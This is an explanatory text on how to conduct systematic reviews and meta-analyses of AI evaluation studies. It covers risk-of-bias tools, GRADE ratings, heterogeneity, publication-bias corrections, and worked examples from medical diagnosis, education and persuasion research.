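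## Systematic reviews of evaluation studies

A systematic review finds, selects and appraises studies by a method fixed in advance, so that reviewers don't just read a few and trust the ones that agree. This is useful for questions such as how well language models diagnose illness, which many studies have addressed using different models, cases and prompts. Medical researchers developed the steps over decades, and most of them also suit AI, though nearly all are harder to carry out there.

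### The question and the protocol

A systematic review needs a more specific question than "How accurately do language models diagnose patients?" The trial of UK adults with medical questions showed that a model may do well with a full written case while the people who consult it do much worse. A workable question would be "When a general-purpose language model reads a written case, how often is its first suggestion the correct diagnosis?"

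Reviewers then write a protocol, which sets out which studies they will accept and how they will search for and analyse them. They register it publicly so that readers can see whether the plan changed once the results were known. Abd-alrazaq, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) registered the protocol for *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* with PROSPERO, an international register of reviews. Changes are acceptable if reviewers disclose them. For example, *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) lists a later search date and extra databases as departures from the plan.

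Reviewers of AI first have to decide what counts as AI, a step that reviewers of a drug don't need. Two earlier reviews of the diabetes question included the same 13 studies, but Abd-alrazaq and colleagues judged that six of them didn't belong because they used traditional statistics or predicted something else. Their rule counts logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, as AI only if it comes with features such as automated selection of predictors.

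A protocol for language models also has to cover models that don't exist yet, because newer ones will probably come out before the review is finished. It can do this with a rule such as "any general-purpose model available to the public when the study began" instead of a list of specific models.

### The search

Abd-alrazaq and colleagues searched seven databases, including Google Scholar, from which they took the first 100 results. They also checked the references of the studies they included and looked for later papers that cited those studies. They accepted only peer-reviewed articles, conference papers and dissertations. *Detection and Management of Geographic Atrophy Secondary to Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI that reads retinal images, went further by also excluding conference proceedings.

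For language models, such rules would exclude much of the evidence. Many results appear only in preprints, on leaderboards or in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and their tests of it. The same result may appear in several of these sources, so reviewers need to check for duplicates. They also need to save dated copies of web pages that may change. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that a benchmark may have several leaderboards with different set-ups, and that many leaderboards omit new models.

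Unpublished results are even harder to find. A US regulator had every antidepressant trial on file, so researchers could show that unfavourable trials had not been published. Most AI evaluations are not in any such register, and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected that some uplift studies would never become public.

### Screening and extraction

Two reviewers usually screen the titles and abstracts separately, then read the full text of whatever remains. They often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

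$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on 429 of 472 abstracts (91%) and a kappa of 0.818, which is the value the formula gives if chance agreement is 50%. But only 60 of the 472 abstracts reached the next stage, and two reviewers who each picked 60 at random would agree on about 78% of the abstracts, mostly by rejecting the same ones. With that level of chance agreement, kappa would be about 0.59, which is respectable but much lower.

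Next, reviewers copy the details and results of each study into a standard form. A drug trial usually has one main result, but an AI study may report results for a dozen models, each tested with several prompts. Abd-alrazaq and colleagues used only the best model from each study to avoid counting the same patients twice. They acknowledge that this makes AI look better than it is, because which model scores highest is partly due to chance. They therefore repeated the analysis with the worst model from each study, which gives a cautious lower estimate.

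The same label can also refer to different measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is normally the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has a condition above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one study of ten ways to predict bleeding, Waldock and colleagues list values of 0.61 to 0.82 under "AUROC", the full name of this measure, and 0.06 to 0.19 under "AUC". The lower values must come from another measure, probably one that depends on how rare bleeding is. If the review's pooled AUC of 0.652 includes them, it is too low.

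For a language model, the form should also record the exact version, the date of access, the prompts, the settings and the number of runs. Published reports often omit these details. If the model and the test items are still available, reviewers can run the test again to fill a gap, which medical reviewers can't do with a drug trial.

### Tools for judging risk of bias

Reviewers then need to appraise each included study. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reporting completeness from risk of bias, which reviewers often confuse. Reporting completeness is whether an article describes what the researchers did, and risk of bias is whether what they did could have distorted the result. A fully reported study can therefore still have a high risk of bias.

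| Tool | Purpose | Studies it covers | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUADAS-2 (2011) | Risk of bias | Diagnostic accuracy | How did researchers choose patients, run the test, establish the right answer and account for every patient? |
| QUADAS-3 (2026) | Risk of bias | Diagnostic accuracy, one estimate at a time | How far does the study depart from an ideal trial in its participants, test, target condition and analysis? |
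| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Risk of bias and quality of development | Prediction models | Were the data, predictors, outcome and analysis sound, both in building the model and in testing it? |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting | Diagnostic accuracy of AI | Does the article give the data sources, the model version and the rule for turning outputs into diagnoses? |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Reporting | Studies using language models | Does the article describe how researchers used and tested the model? |

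Reviewers could use QUADAS-2 (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) to assess a hypothetical study that gives a language model 200 cases from medical journals, tries five prompts and reports the best score. In the first domain, patient selection, they check whether the patients were a random or consecutive sample. Journals publish unusual cases, so the risk of bias is high if the study's claim is about ordinary patients.

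The second domain covers the index test, which is the test under study. The researchers chose the prompt after seeing the scores, so the risk is high here too. The reviewer also checks whether anyone interpreting the test already knew the right answer, as a radiologist would after seeing the biopsy result. A language model may have been trained on the published case, but outsiders usually can't check, so the reviewer has to answer "unclear".

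The third domain, the reference standard, covers whether the answer key is reliable. The last, flow and timing, covers whether the analysis included every patient. Suppose the model refuses to answer 20 of the 200 cases and gets 144 of the other 180 right. Its accuracy is 80% if the researchers drop the refusals and 72% if they count them as failures.

Reviewers often adapt the questions in risk-of-bias tools to suit language models. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* replaces patient selection with the selection of exam questions, and checks whether researchers fixed the prompts, temperature and model versions in advance. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* adds questions about the number of runs and any later changes to the prompts. These changes are sensible, but ratings from differently adapted tools are hard to compare. Kachmar and colleagues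 cite a review in which 11 of 42 studies of AI for detecting tooth decay had a low risk of bias in every QUADAS-2 domain. Another review, which used a modified tool, rated 19 of 23 studies as low risk. The two reviews covered different studies, so the tool may explain only part of the difference.

QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers begin by stating their question and describing the ideal trial that would answer it. They then judge each accuracy estimate separately, which *Quadas-3* (2026) lists among the most important changes from the older version. Separate judgments suit AI evaluations well because a study may report a sound result for one model and an unsound result for another.

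### The unfinished QUADAS-AI

A version for AI has been in preparation since 2021. *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024) set out a plan to finish it by the end of 2024 through expert surveys and rounds of voting. Kachmar and colleagues looked for the final version on 30 September 2026 and did not find it.

Reviews that use the name QUADAS-AI do not all describe the same tool. Shi and colleagues explain that QUADAS-AI has no complete list of questions, so they compiled nine of their own in four domains. *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma* describes a tool with five domains, one of which covers the input data. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* describes a tool with the same four domains as QUADAS-2. A rating of "low risk of bias on QUADAS-AI" therefore means little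 unless the review lists the questions.

### Prediction models and reporting guidelines

PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a finished tool for models that estimate the probability of a condition or a future event. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* counts 34 questions in it, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Abd-alrazaq and colleagues rated a study as high risk overall if any one domain was high risk. This rule is cautious, but if nearly every study is rated high risk, the overall rating can't help a reader choose between them.

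Poor reporting can also make a study look biased under this tool. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older PROBAST because many of the studies it reviewed did not report details that the new version requires, such as safeguards against test data leaking into training. Ratings from the new version would have reflected missing information more than proven faults. Most of the tool's questions about model development would raise the same problem for a commercial language model, since developers rarely disclose their training data.

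Reporting guidelines such as STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM help authors supply the missing details. They don't measure quality, although researchers often use them as if they did. Researchers used CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, to score studies so often that its 2024 update addressed the practice. López Medina and colleagues found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI, most of which were reporting guidelines. Only 11.4% met the review's standard for rigour, which required testing on independent data and attention to how those data were collected.

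### Flaws that the tools miss

The existing tools suit an AI system that one team trains for one task and then leaves unchanged, whereas a general-purpose language model has many uses and may change after release. Kachmar and colleagues say their framework has no dedicated solution for undisclosed training data or for hosted models that change during a study. In *GUEST*, a set of guidelines for using AI in reviews, Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026) explain that a provider may change its safety filters or hidden instructions daily or even hourly without notice. Two studies that name the same model could therefore have tested different systems without either team knowing.

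The tools also barely cover elicitation. Most of their questions concern reasons a score might be too high, such as a prompt chosen after seeing the results. A careful study that tests for dangerous abilities with one prompt, fixed in advance, could be rated at low risk of bias and still badly understate what the model can do.

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* is closer to what reviewers of language models need. It covers studies in which people judge a model's answers to free-text questions, such as tests of medical chatbots. It doesn't cover multiple-choice benchmarks, tests graded by another AI or most tests of agents. Reviewers of those studies should add their own questions about leaked answers, elicitation, repeated runs and the grader, and publish these questions with the review.

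### Synthesis and GRADE

Reviewers next decide whether the studies are similar enough to pool statistically. Shi and colleagues judged that their 41 studies differed too much in AI design, type of image, measures and methods of validation, so they described the results instead of pooling them. Kachmar and colleagues recommend presenting each kind of study separately and never combining the appraisals into a single quality score.

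After appraising individual studies, reviewers use GRADE, medicine's system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosing Obstructive Sleep Apnea Using Photoplethysmography* applies it to AI diagnosis alongside QUADAS-2. Well-designed accuracy studies can start at high certainty without randomisation because they measure how often a test is right rather than the effects of using it. Benchmark studies could reasonably start at high certainty too.

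Suppose a review finds 12 studies in which language models correctly diagnosed 85% of 3,000 written cases. The models' developers ran half of the studies and chose which results to publish.

| GRADE area | "These models diagnose at least 80% of written cases correctly" | "People at home who consult these models learn the right diagnosis" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | Down one: models may have trained on the cases | Down one: same reason |
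| Inconsistency | No change if the studies roughly agree | No change |
| Indirectness | No change | Down two: no members of the public took part |
| Imprecision | No change: 3,000 cases | No change |
| Publication bias | Down one | Down one |
| Certainty | Low | Very low |

Kachmar and colleagues point out that nobody has validated a way of translating appraisals of such AI studies into GRADE ratings, so another reviewer might reasonably lower these ratings by more or less. GRADE also treats all indirect evidence as weaker, regardless of the direction in which it probably errs. For example, studies of older models would be indirect evidence for a claim that current models diagnose at least 80% of written cases. But current models are probably better than older ones, so the age of the models studied would be a poor reason to doubt the claim.

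### Updating

Abd-alrazaq and colleagues reran their search every two weeks for six months and stopped four months before publication. Shi and colleagues' second search covered only ten months but supplied 176 of their 979 records.

Updates to a review of language models mostly add different models, whereas updates to a drug review usually add more patients who took the same drug, which makes the estimate more precise. If reviewers pool the new results with the old ones, the average will not describe any model in use. It is better to keep each generation of models separate and to state the date of the last search beside the conclusion.

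### AI as a reviewer

Reviewers increasingly use AI for some of this work, although it may miss relevant studies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of benchmarks, used GPT-4o mini to cut 2,189 articles to 522, of which human reviewers kept 445 (85%). On a sample of 50 articles, the model had an F1 score of 84%. F1 combines the share of selected articles that are relevant with the share of relevant articles that are selected. If the first share was 85%, the second was about 83%, which suggests that the model discarded roughly 90 relevant articles. Kitchenham and colleagues advise against F1 because it treats a missed study and a wrongly included one as equally bad, although reviewers can still remove the second. They also cite an examination of 29 papers that tested language models on screening. Among those that used published reviews as the answer key,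 only one reported using reviews that could not have been in the model's training data. Cochrane, an international network that produces medical reviews, plans a better test. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol for a study that will run AI tools alongside the usual human process inside Cochrane reviews. The study, which has no results yet, covers data extraction and the screening of abstracts and full texts, and will measure errors and their impact as well as time saved. Researchers can add or drop tools without restarting the study, which should help it keep up with new models.

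### How researchers design and report benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed whether benchmarks measure what their creators say they measure (this review is separate from the medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues). They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 445, and 29 experts answered 21 questions about each.

Of these articles, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

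Many benchmarks also use whatever questions were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems have numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder arithmetic.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the articles separately, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa, which is moderate. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, an error of several points wouldn't change the conclusion that statistical testing was rare.

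*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, includes a review of advice on AI evaluation rather than of benchmarks. They registered their plan in advance, found 748 candidate papers and included 52 that proposed ways to conduct or report AI evaluations. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations and classified them by features such as type and purpose, with agreement (kappa) between 0.865 and 0.895. They sorted the recommendations into five groups: design, preparation, execution, later use and maintenance, and publication. They based the checklist in their audit of published scores on the resulting framework.

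The high agreement shows that the two reviewers understood the recommendations the same way, but not that the recommendations work. Fifty papers could recommend a practice that nobody has tested. To find out whether a practice helps, researchers would have to compare evaluations that follow it with similar ones that don't, for instance by checking which results others can reproduce.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

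Akhtar and colleagues studied how benchmarks lose their ability to distinguish the best models, which they call saturation. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents from major developers and added others from widely cited papers. They kept text-based benchmarks with enough public data and filled gaps with further searches. Because of this selection, the final set of 60 isn't a random sample of all benchmarks.

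For each one, they compared the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right], \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap between the two scores is small compared with the noise (SE). By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation ($S$ of 0.7 or more).

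That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides by the number of items, $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top five models on a 500-item benchmark score between 86% and 90%. The index is then 0.84, which counts as high saturation, but with the usual standard error it would be 0.02, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with the usual standard error, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weak evidence that about half are saturated.

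The index also doesn't measure whether a task is solved, since five models that all score 10% would produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and recognise that better models may later get clearly different scores on the same test.

They conclude that hiding the test questions doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks in general would run from about 7% to 93%. The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated is partly a result of the formula, because a larger $n$ lowers the index for any given gap in scores. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but this trend wasn't statistically significant.

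### Weak tests and false conclusions

A review can show that many tests are weak without showing which of their conclusions are false. Bean and colleagues found that 84% of articles used no error estimates or statistical tests, but this doesn't mean that 84% of the comparisons are wrong. If one model scores 90% and another 70% on 1,000 items, the margin of error on the gap is about 3 points, so the lead is real even if nobody calculated the margin. A one-point lead on 200 items would be very weak evidence that one model is better, but the review would count an article reporting either result in the same way if it left out error estimates and statistical tests.

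Bean and colleagues also apply their own checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They find no error analysis and no reserved set of unseen questions, and think leaked answers have probably raised scores over time. They still consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but doubt the further claim that it measures logical reasoning.

To find out whether a weakness matters, researchers have to correct it and see if the result changes. *BenchMarker* found that removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models but removing leaked questions did not, although both would count as faults on a checklist.

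Medical imaging has stronger evidence of this kind. Kachmar and colleagues cite a review of 86 scan-reading AI systems that researchers had also tested on data from outside the original source. Performance fell for 70 of them. Because every system had a second result, the reviewers could see how often the first had been too optimistic. Reuel and colleagues' audit found that most AI benchmark scores have no second result.

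## Meta-analysis of evaluation results

When several studies address the same question, reviewers can pool their results in a meta-analysis. Pooling produces an average even if the studies measured very different things, so readers also need to know how much the results varied.

### Pooling five uplift studies

Suppose five uplift studies find that access to an AI model raises people's success rates by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18 percentage points, each with a standard error of 3 points. A meta-analysis takes a weighted average in which precise studies count for more:

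$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\text{SE}_i^2+\tau^2}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the result of study $i$, $\text{SE}_i$ is its standard error, and $\tau^2$ is the between-study variance, which measures how much the true effects differ across studies. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, so $\tau^2$ is zero. The pooled effect is then 10 points, with a standard error of $3/\sqrt{5}$, or 1.3, and a 95% interval from 7.4 to 12.6.

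That assumption fits these studies badly. If the true effect were 10 points everywhere, results of 2 and 18 would both be surprising. Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from the fixed-effect average, measured in standard errors:

$$Q = \sum \frac{(y_i-\hat{\mu})^2}{\text{SE}_i^2} = \frac{64+25+0+25+64}{9} \approx 19.8$$

Chance alone would give a Q of about 4, which is one less than the number of studies, $k$. The excess is the basis for I-squared, the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies:

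$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q} = \frac{15.8}{19.8} \approx 80\%$$

A random-effects analysis allows for these differences. Because the five standard errors are equal, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the results minus the part due to chance, or $44.5 - 9 = 35.5$. The true effects therefore have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The pooled effect is still 10, but its standard error rises to $\sqrt{44.5/5}$, or 3.0, and its interval widens to about 4 to 16.

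That interval is for the average effect. The prediction interval is for the true effect in one new setting:

$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat{\mu})^2} = 10 \pm 3.18\sqrt{35.5+8.9} \approx -11 \text{ to } 31$$

The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because five studies give only a rough estimate of $\tau$.

| Interval | Range in points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect | 7.4 to 12.6 | The true effect, if all five studies share one |
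| Random-effects | 4 to 16 | The average of the true effects |
| Prediction | −11 to 31 | The true effect in a new, similar setting |

A decision-maker can conclude that AI helps on average in settings like these. But a company thinking of buying the model cannot assume that its own staff will gain 10 points, and under the assumptions of the analysis there is about a 12% chance that they would perform worse with the model. The company would do better to find out how the study that found a gain of 18 points differed from the one that found 2, and which of them its own work resembles. If the task were dangerous, a regulator should worry more about the possible gain of 31 points than about the average gain of 10.

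If the five studies had found 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points, the average would again be 10. But $\tau^2$ would be zero and the prediction interval would run from about 6 to 14, so the company could rely on a gain.

I-squared depends on the size of the studies as well as on how widely true effects vary, so it is easy to misread as a measure of that variation alone. The Cochrane Handbook labels values of 50% to 90% "substantial" and 75% to 100% "considerable". *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation* applies these bands to dental scans. If each study had ten times as many participants and the true effects varied just as much, an I-squared of 80% would rise to about 98%, while the prediction interval would hardly change. Evaluations with thousands of items therefore nearly always have a high I-squared, and $\tau$ or the prediction interval is more informative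 about how widely effects vary.

Random-effects analysis also gives small studies more weight than fixed-effect analysis does. If a large study has a standard error of 1 point and a small one has 5, the large study gets 96% of the weight in a fixed-effect analysis but only 62% in a random-effects analysis with $\tau^2 = 35.5$. This is a drawback if small studies are the most likely to have exaggerated results.

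### Contrasts and raw accuracies

An uplift study reports the difference in performance between people with AI and people without it. Suppose one study uses an easy task, on which success rises from 80% to 88% with AI, and another uses a hard task, on which it rises from 20% to 28%. Both found a gain of 8 points, so the pooled difference describes both fairly. The average success rate with AI, 58%, describes neither study and would change if a third study used an easier task. Subtracting the control group's result removes most of the effect of task difficulty, but this isn't possible with a raw accuracy score, which has no control group.

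Meta-analyses that combine studies with different outcomes need a common scale. Most use Hedges' $g$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A $g$ of 0.5 means that the average person with AI does as well as someone at the 69th percentile without it.

Contrasts from different studies are comparable only if their control groups are comparable. *ChatGPT in Education* (2025) objects that many studies of learning define the treatment loosely and have mismatched or poorly described controls, so pooled effects could be too high or too low. A pooled contrast can also rest on too few studies. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of how long clinicians took with and without a language model. The average difference was 0.4 minutes,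 with an interval from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower and an I-squared of 70%. With only three studies, the multiplier in the prediction interval is 12.7, so the interval extends roughly 50 minutes in each direction, which is too wide to usefully predict the difference in another clinic.

Many meta-analyses still pool raw accuracies. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* pooled 39 studies and found an accuracy of 63.7%, with a narrow interval of 60.3% to 67.1%, but the prediction interval runs from about 30% to 92%. One included study reported that ChatGPT answered all 30 oral surgery questions correctly, while another reported an accuracy of 25.6% for ChatGPT-4 on 30 prosthodontics questions. The studies also mix GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and other outdated models, so the pooled figure isn't the accuracy of any one system on any one exam.

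Results also vary widely between studies of diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. On average, the systems ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases (interval 35.1% to 51.6%). I-squared was 99.6%, and the between-study variance implies a prediction interval of roughly 10% to 80%.

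The choice of test explains much of this range. Systems averaged 52.0% on the RareBench tests but 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, where more of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. That 30-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap between systems with extra help, such as a search tool or specialised training, and plain language models. One system, DeepRare, scored between 29% and 73% depending on the test. The overall figure of 43.3% therefore depends on which benchmarks researchers chose. It may also be too high, since 18 of the 19 results came from cases that the models might have seen in training. A system called MINT diagnosed 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its training data and 7.0% when it was not.

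Nguyen and colleagues' most useful evidence for someone building such a system comes from four papers that tested a plain model and an improved version on the same cases. The improved version scored higher in all four, by 4.5 to 36 points.

An earlier and broader meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025), covered 83 studies. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* reports that the models' average accuracy across those studies was 52.1%, and that they were about level with non-expert physicians and 15.8 points behind experts. The comparisons with physicians are more meaningful than the 52.1%, provided that doctors and models faced the same cases. But most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, so nobody could check how much prompting mattered.

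Raw scores can support a useful analysis if analysts keep the benchmarks separate. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected scores for 92 openly available models on 12 benchmarks, all with the same harness settings. They then predicted each benchmark's scores from features of the models. Knowing more than a model's size and quantity of training data improved the predictions by 3% to 28% in relative terms. For example, 15% to 25% of computer code in the training data seemed to be the best balance between coding and language tasks. These are associations, because models with more code in their training data may differ in other ways too, but they don't depend on averaging an easy test with a hard one. (Merging benchmarks into a single capability index is a separate problem.)

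### Results that are not independent

The formulas above treat every result as independent. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in early diagnosis of mosquito-borne viral infections* pooled 104 accuracy figures for individual models, but several studies tested more than one model. Models tested on the same patients tend to do well or badly together. If the 104 results came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 42 independent results, and the interval around the average should be about 1.6 times as wide as the formulas give.

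Analysts can keep all the results and allow for the grouping. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had 370 effects from only 106 experiments, so they used a three-level model:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_j + v_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The result $y_{ij}$ is effect $i$ in experiment $j$. The term $u_j$ is what all effects in experiment $j$ have in common, $v_{ij}$ is the real variation between effects within it, and $e_{ij}$ is sampling error. Ten effects from one experiment count for more than one effect, but for much less than ten experiments. A simpler check is to leave out all the results of one study at a time and see whether the average changes, as the review of dental scans did.

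Separate teams in AI research often test the same model or use the same benchmark, and these methods can miss this further kind of overlap. GPT-4 or GPT-4o was the base model for 11 of the 19 results in the rare-disease review. If these models had memorised some of the cases, several of those results would be too high, and averaging would not cancel the error. If the errors of any two of the 19 results had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be about as precise as the average of three independent results. A better analysis would include a term for each model and each benchmark as well as each study, though 15 studies are too few to estimate many such terms.

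Meta-analyses can also overlap with each other. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists ten earlier meta-analyses of language models in education, most of them covering 2022 to 2024. These probably share many studies, so ten positive conclusions are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Huang and colleagues also note that most of the ten pool different kinds of outcome.

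### Tests for missing studies

Publication bias can inflate a pooled average. Analysts rarely have the unpublished results, so they usually have to look for signs in the published results that others are missing.

A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with low results went unpublished, one lower corner of the funnel will be empty.

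Egger's test checks for this by fitting a line:

$$y_i = a + b\,\text{SE}_i + e_i$$

If small studies don't report systematically different effects, the slope $b$ should be about zero. Trim-and-fill instead removes the most extreme small studies from the fuller side until the funnel looks symmetrical, and then estimates the funnel's centre. It then puts those studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each one, and calculates a new average.

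PET-PEESE uses the fitted line to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. PET (the precision-effect test) takes the intercept $a$, where the standard error is zero. PEESE does the same but replaces the standard error with its square. Suppose three studies have standard errors of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and find effects of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The fixed-effect average is 0.37, while the PET estimate is 0.10 and the PEESE estimate is 0.27. PET tends to overcorrect when there is a real effect, so analysts usually switch to PEESE if the PET estimate is significantly different from zero. In this example the PET estimate isn't significant, so they would report 0.10, with a very wide interval.

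None of these methods can identify a missing study. Small studies may report larger effects for good reasons, such as a researcher with 20 participants being able to train each of them properly. Large differences between studies can also make a funnel plot lopsided by chance or hide a real gap. The tests are hardly worth running with fewer than about ten studies.

### ChatGPT and students' learning

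Correcting for publication bias can change a meta-analysis's conclusion. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies which found that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance ($g$ = 0.867). As Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLAMA LIMA*, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers posted a reanalysis of the same data six days later, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Their corrected estimate was 0.37, and they no longer found evidence of any benefit. The reanalysis received far less attention than the original. In April 2026, the journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, retracted the original paper because of discrepancies in the analysis, as 404 Media reported in *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*.

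Correcting for publication bias has a similar effect on the wider literature. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* reanalysed 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education. After correction, the average effect was 0.196 (interval 0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the uncorrected value. The prediction interval ran from −1.5 to 1.9, from large harm to large benefit, so either average would be a poor guide to the effect in any particular school.

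### A living meta-analysis of mathematics lessons

*LLAMA LIMA* is a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, with a continuing search for studies and a new version every two months. The sixth version, from November 2026, includes 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average effect of 0.52 (interval 0.32 to 0.72).

The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.42 between studies, which implies a prediction interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.4 for the average effect in a new study. Most new projects should therefore bring some benefit, but a few would probably do harm. The differences between kinds of lesson are more useful to a school than the overall average. The estimated effect was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher's instruction and 0.09 when it replaced the teacher. However, only four studies tested replacement, and schools that kept their teachers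 may have differed in other ways. Longer use was also associated with larger effects. The estimated effect was 0.39 at one hour of use and 0.14 higher with each doubling of the time.

Strohmaier and colleagues found weak evidence against publication bias, using a method that averages over PET-PEESE and several models of how journals select results. The average effect barely changed, at 0.50, but the lower end of its interval fell from 0.32 to 0.00, so the finding offers limited reassurance. They also cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Boolzen and colleagues of science, technology and mathematics subjects, in which the effect after correction was 0.076. In *LLAMA LIMA*, 17 of the 37 studies did not assign students or classes at random, a problem that correcting for publication bias cannot fix.

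The main advantage of the living format is that mistakes don't stay in the average for long. The sixth version added five studies and removed two. Strohmaier and colleagues had misclassified one study's control group, and the other study had used another team's data without acknowledgement. The average fell from 0.57 to 0.52. By contrast, Wang and Fan's result stood for almost a year.

Frequent updates also make a false alarm more likely if analysts test for significance after each one. The sixth version introduced several new explanations for the differences between studies, including hours of use, which replaced an earlier measure of duration. When analysts can revise such measures after seeing earlier results, readers should treat a new pattern as a hypothesis until later versions confirm it.

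### Persuasion

An average effect near zero can mislead as easily as a large one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared the persuasiveness of messages from language models and from people. Seven studies with 17,422 participants supplied 12 effect estimates. The average difference was 0.02 (interval −0.05 to 0.09), so the meta-analysis found no overall difference in persuasiveness.

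I-squared was 76%. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a prediction interval of about −0.2 to 0.3, so in a new setting a model might be somewhat more or somewhat less persuasive than a person. This spread is much smaller than in the mathematics studies, but I-squared still counts as "considerable" in the Cochrane bands because the samples were large enough to distinguish even modest differences from chance. Models matched people on average, but a new chatbot could still be more persuasive than a human campaigner. The studies tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only five of the 12 comparisons involved a conversation instead of a single message.

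Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model, the topic, or the use of a conversation explained the variation between studies. None of these factors was significant alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation. However, the combined analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 effects. In that analysis, the apparent disadvantage of a single message compared with a conversation grew from 0.05 to 0.49, and GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 models. Such unstable results are typical of overfitting, a risk that Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge.

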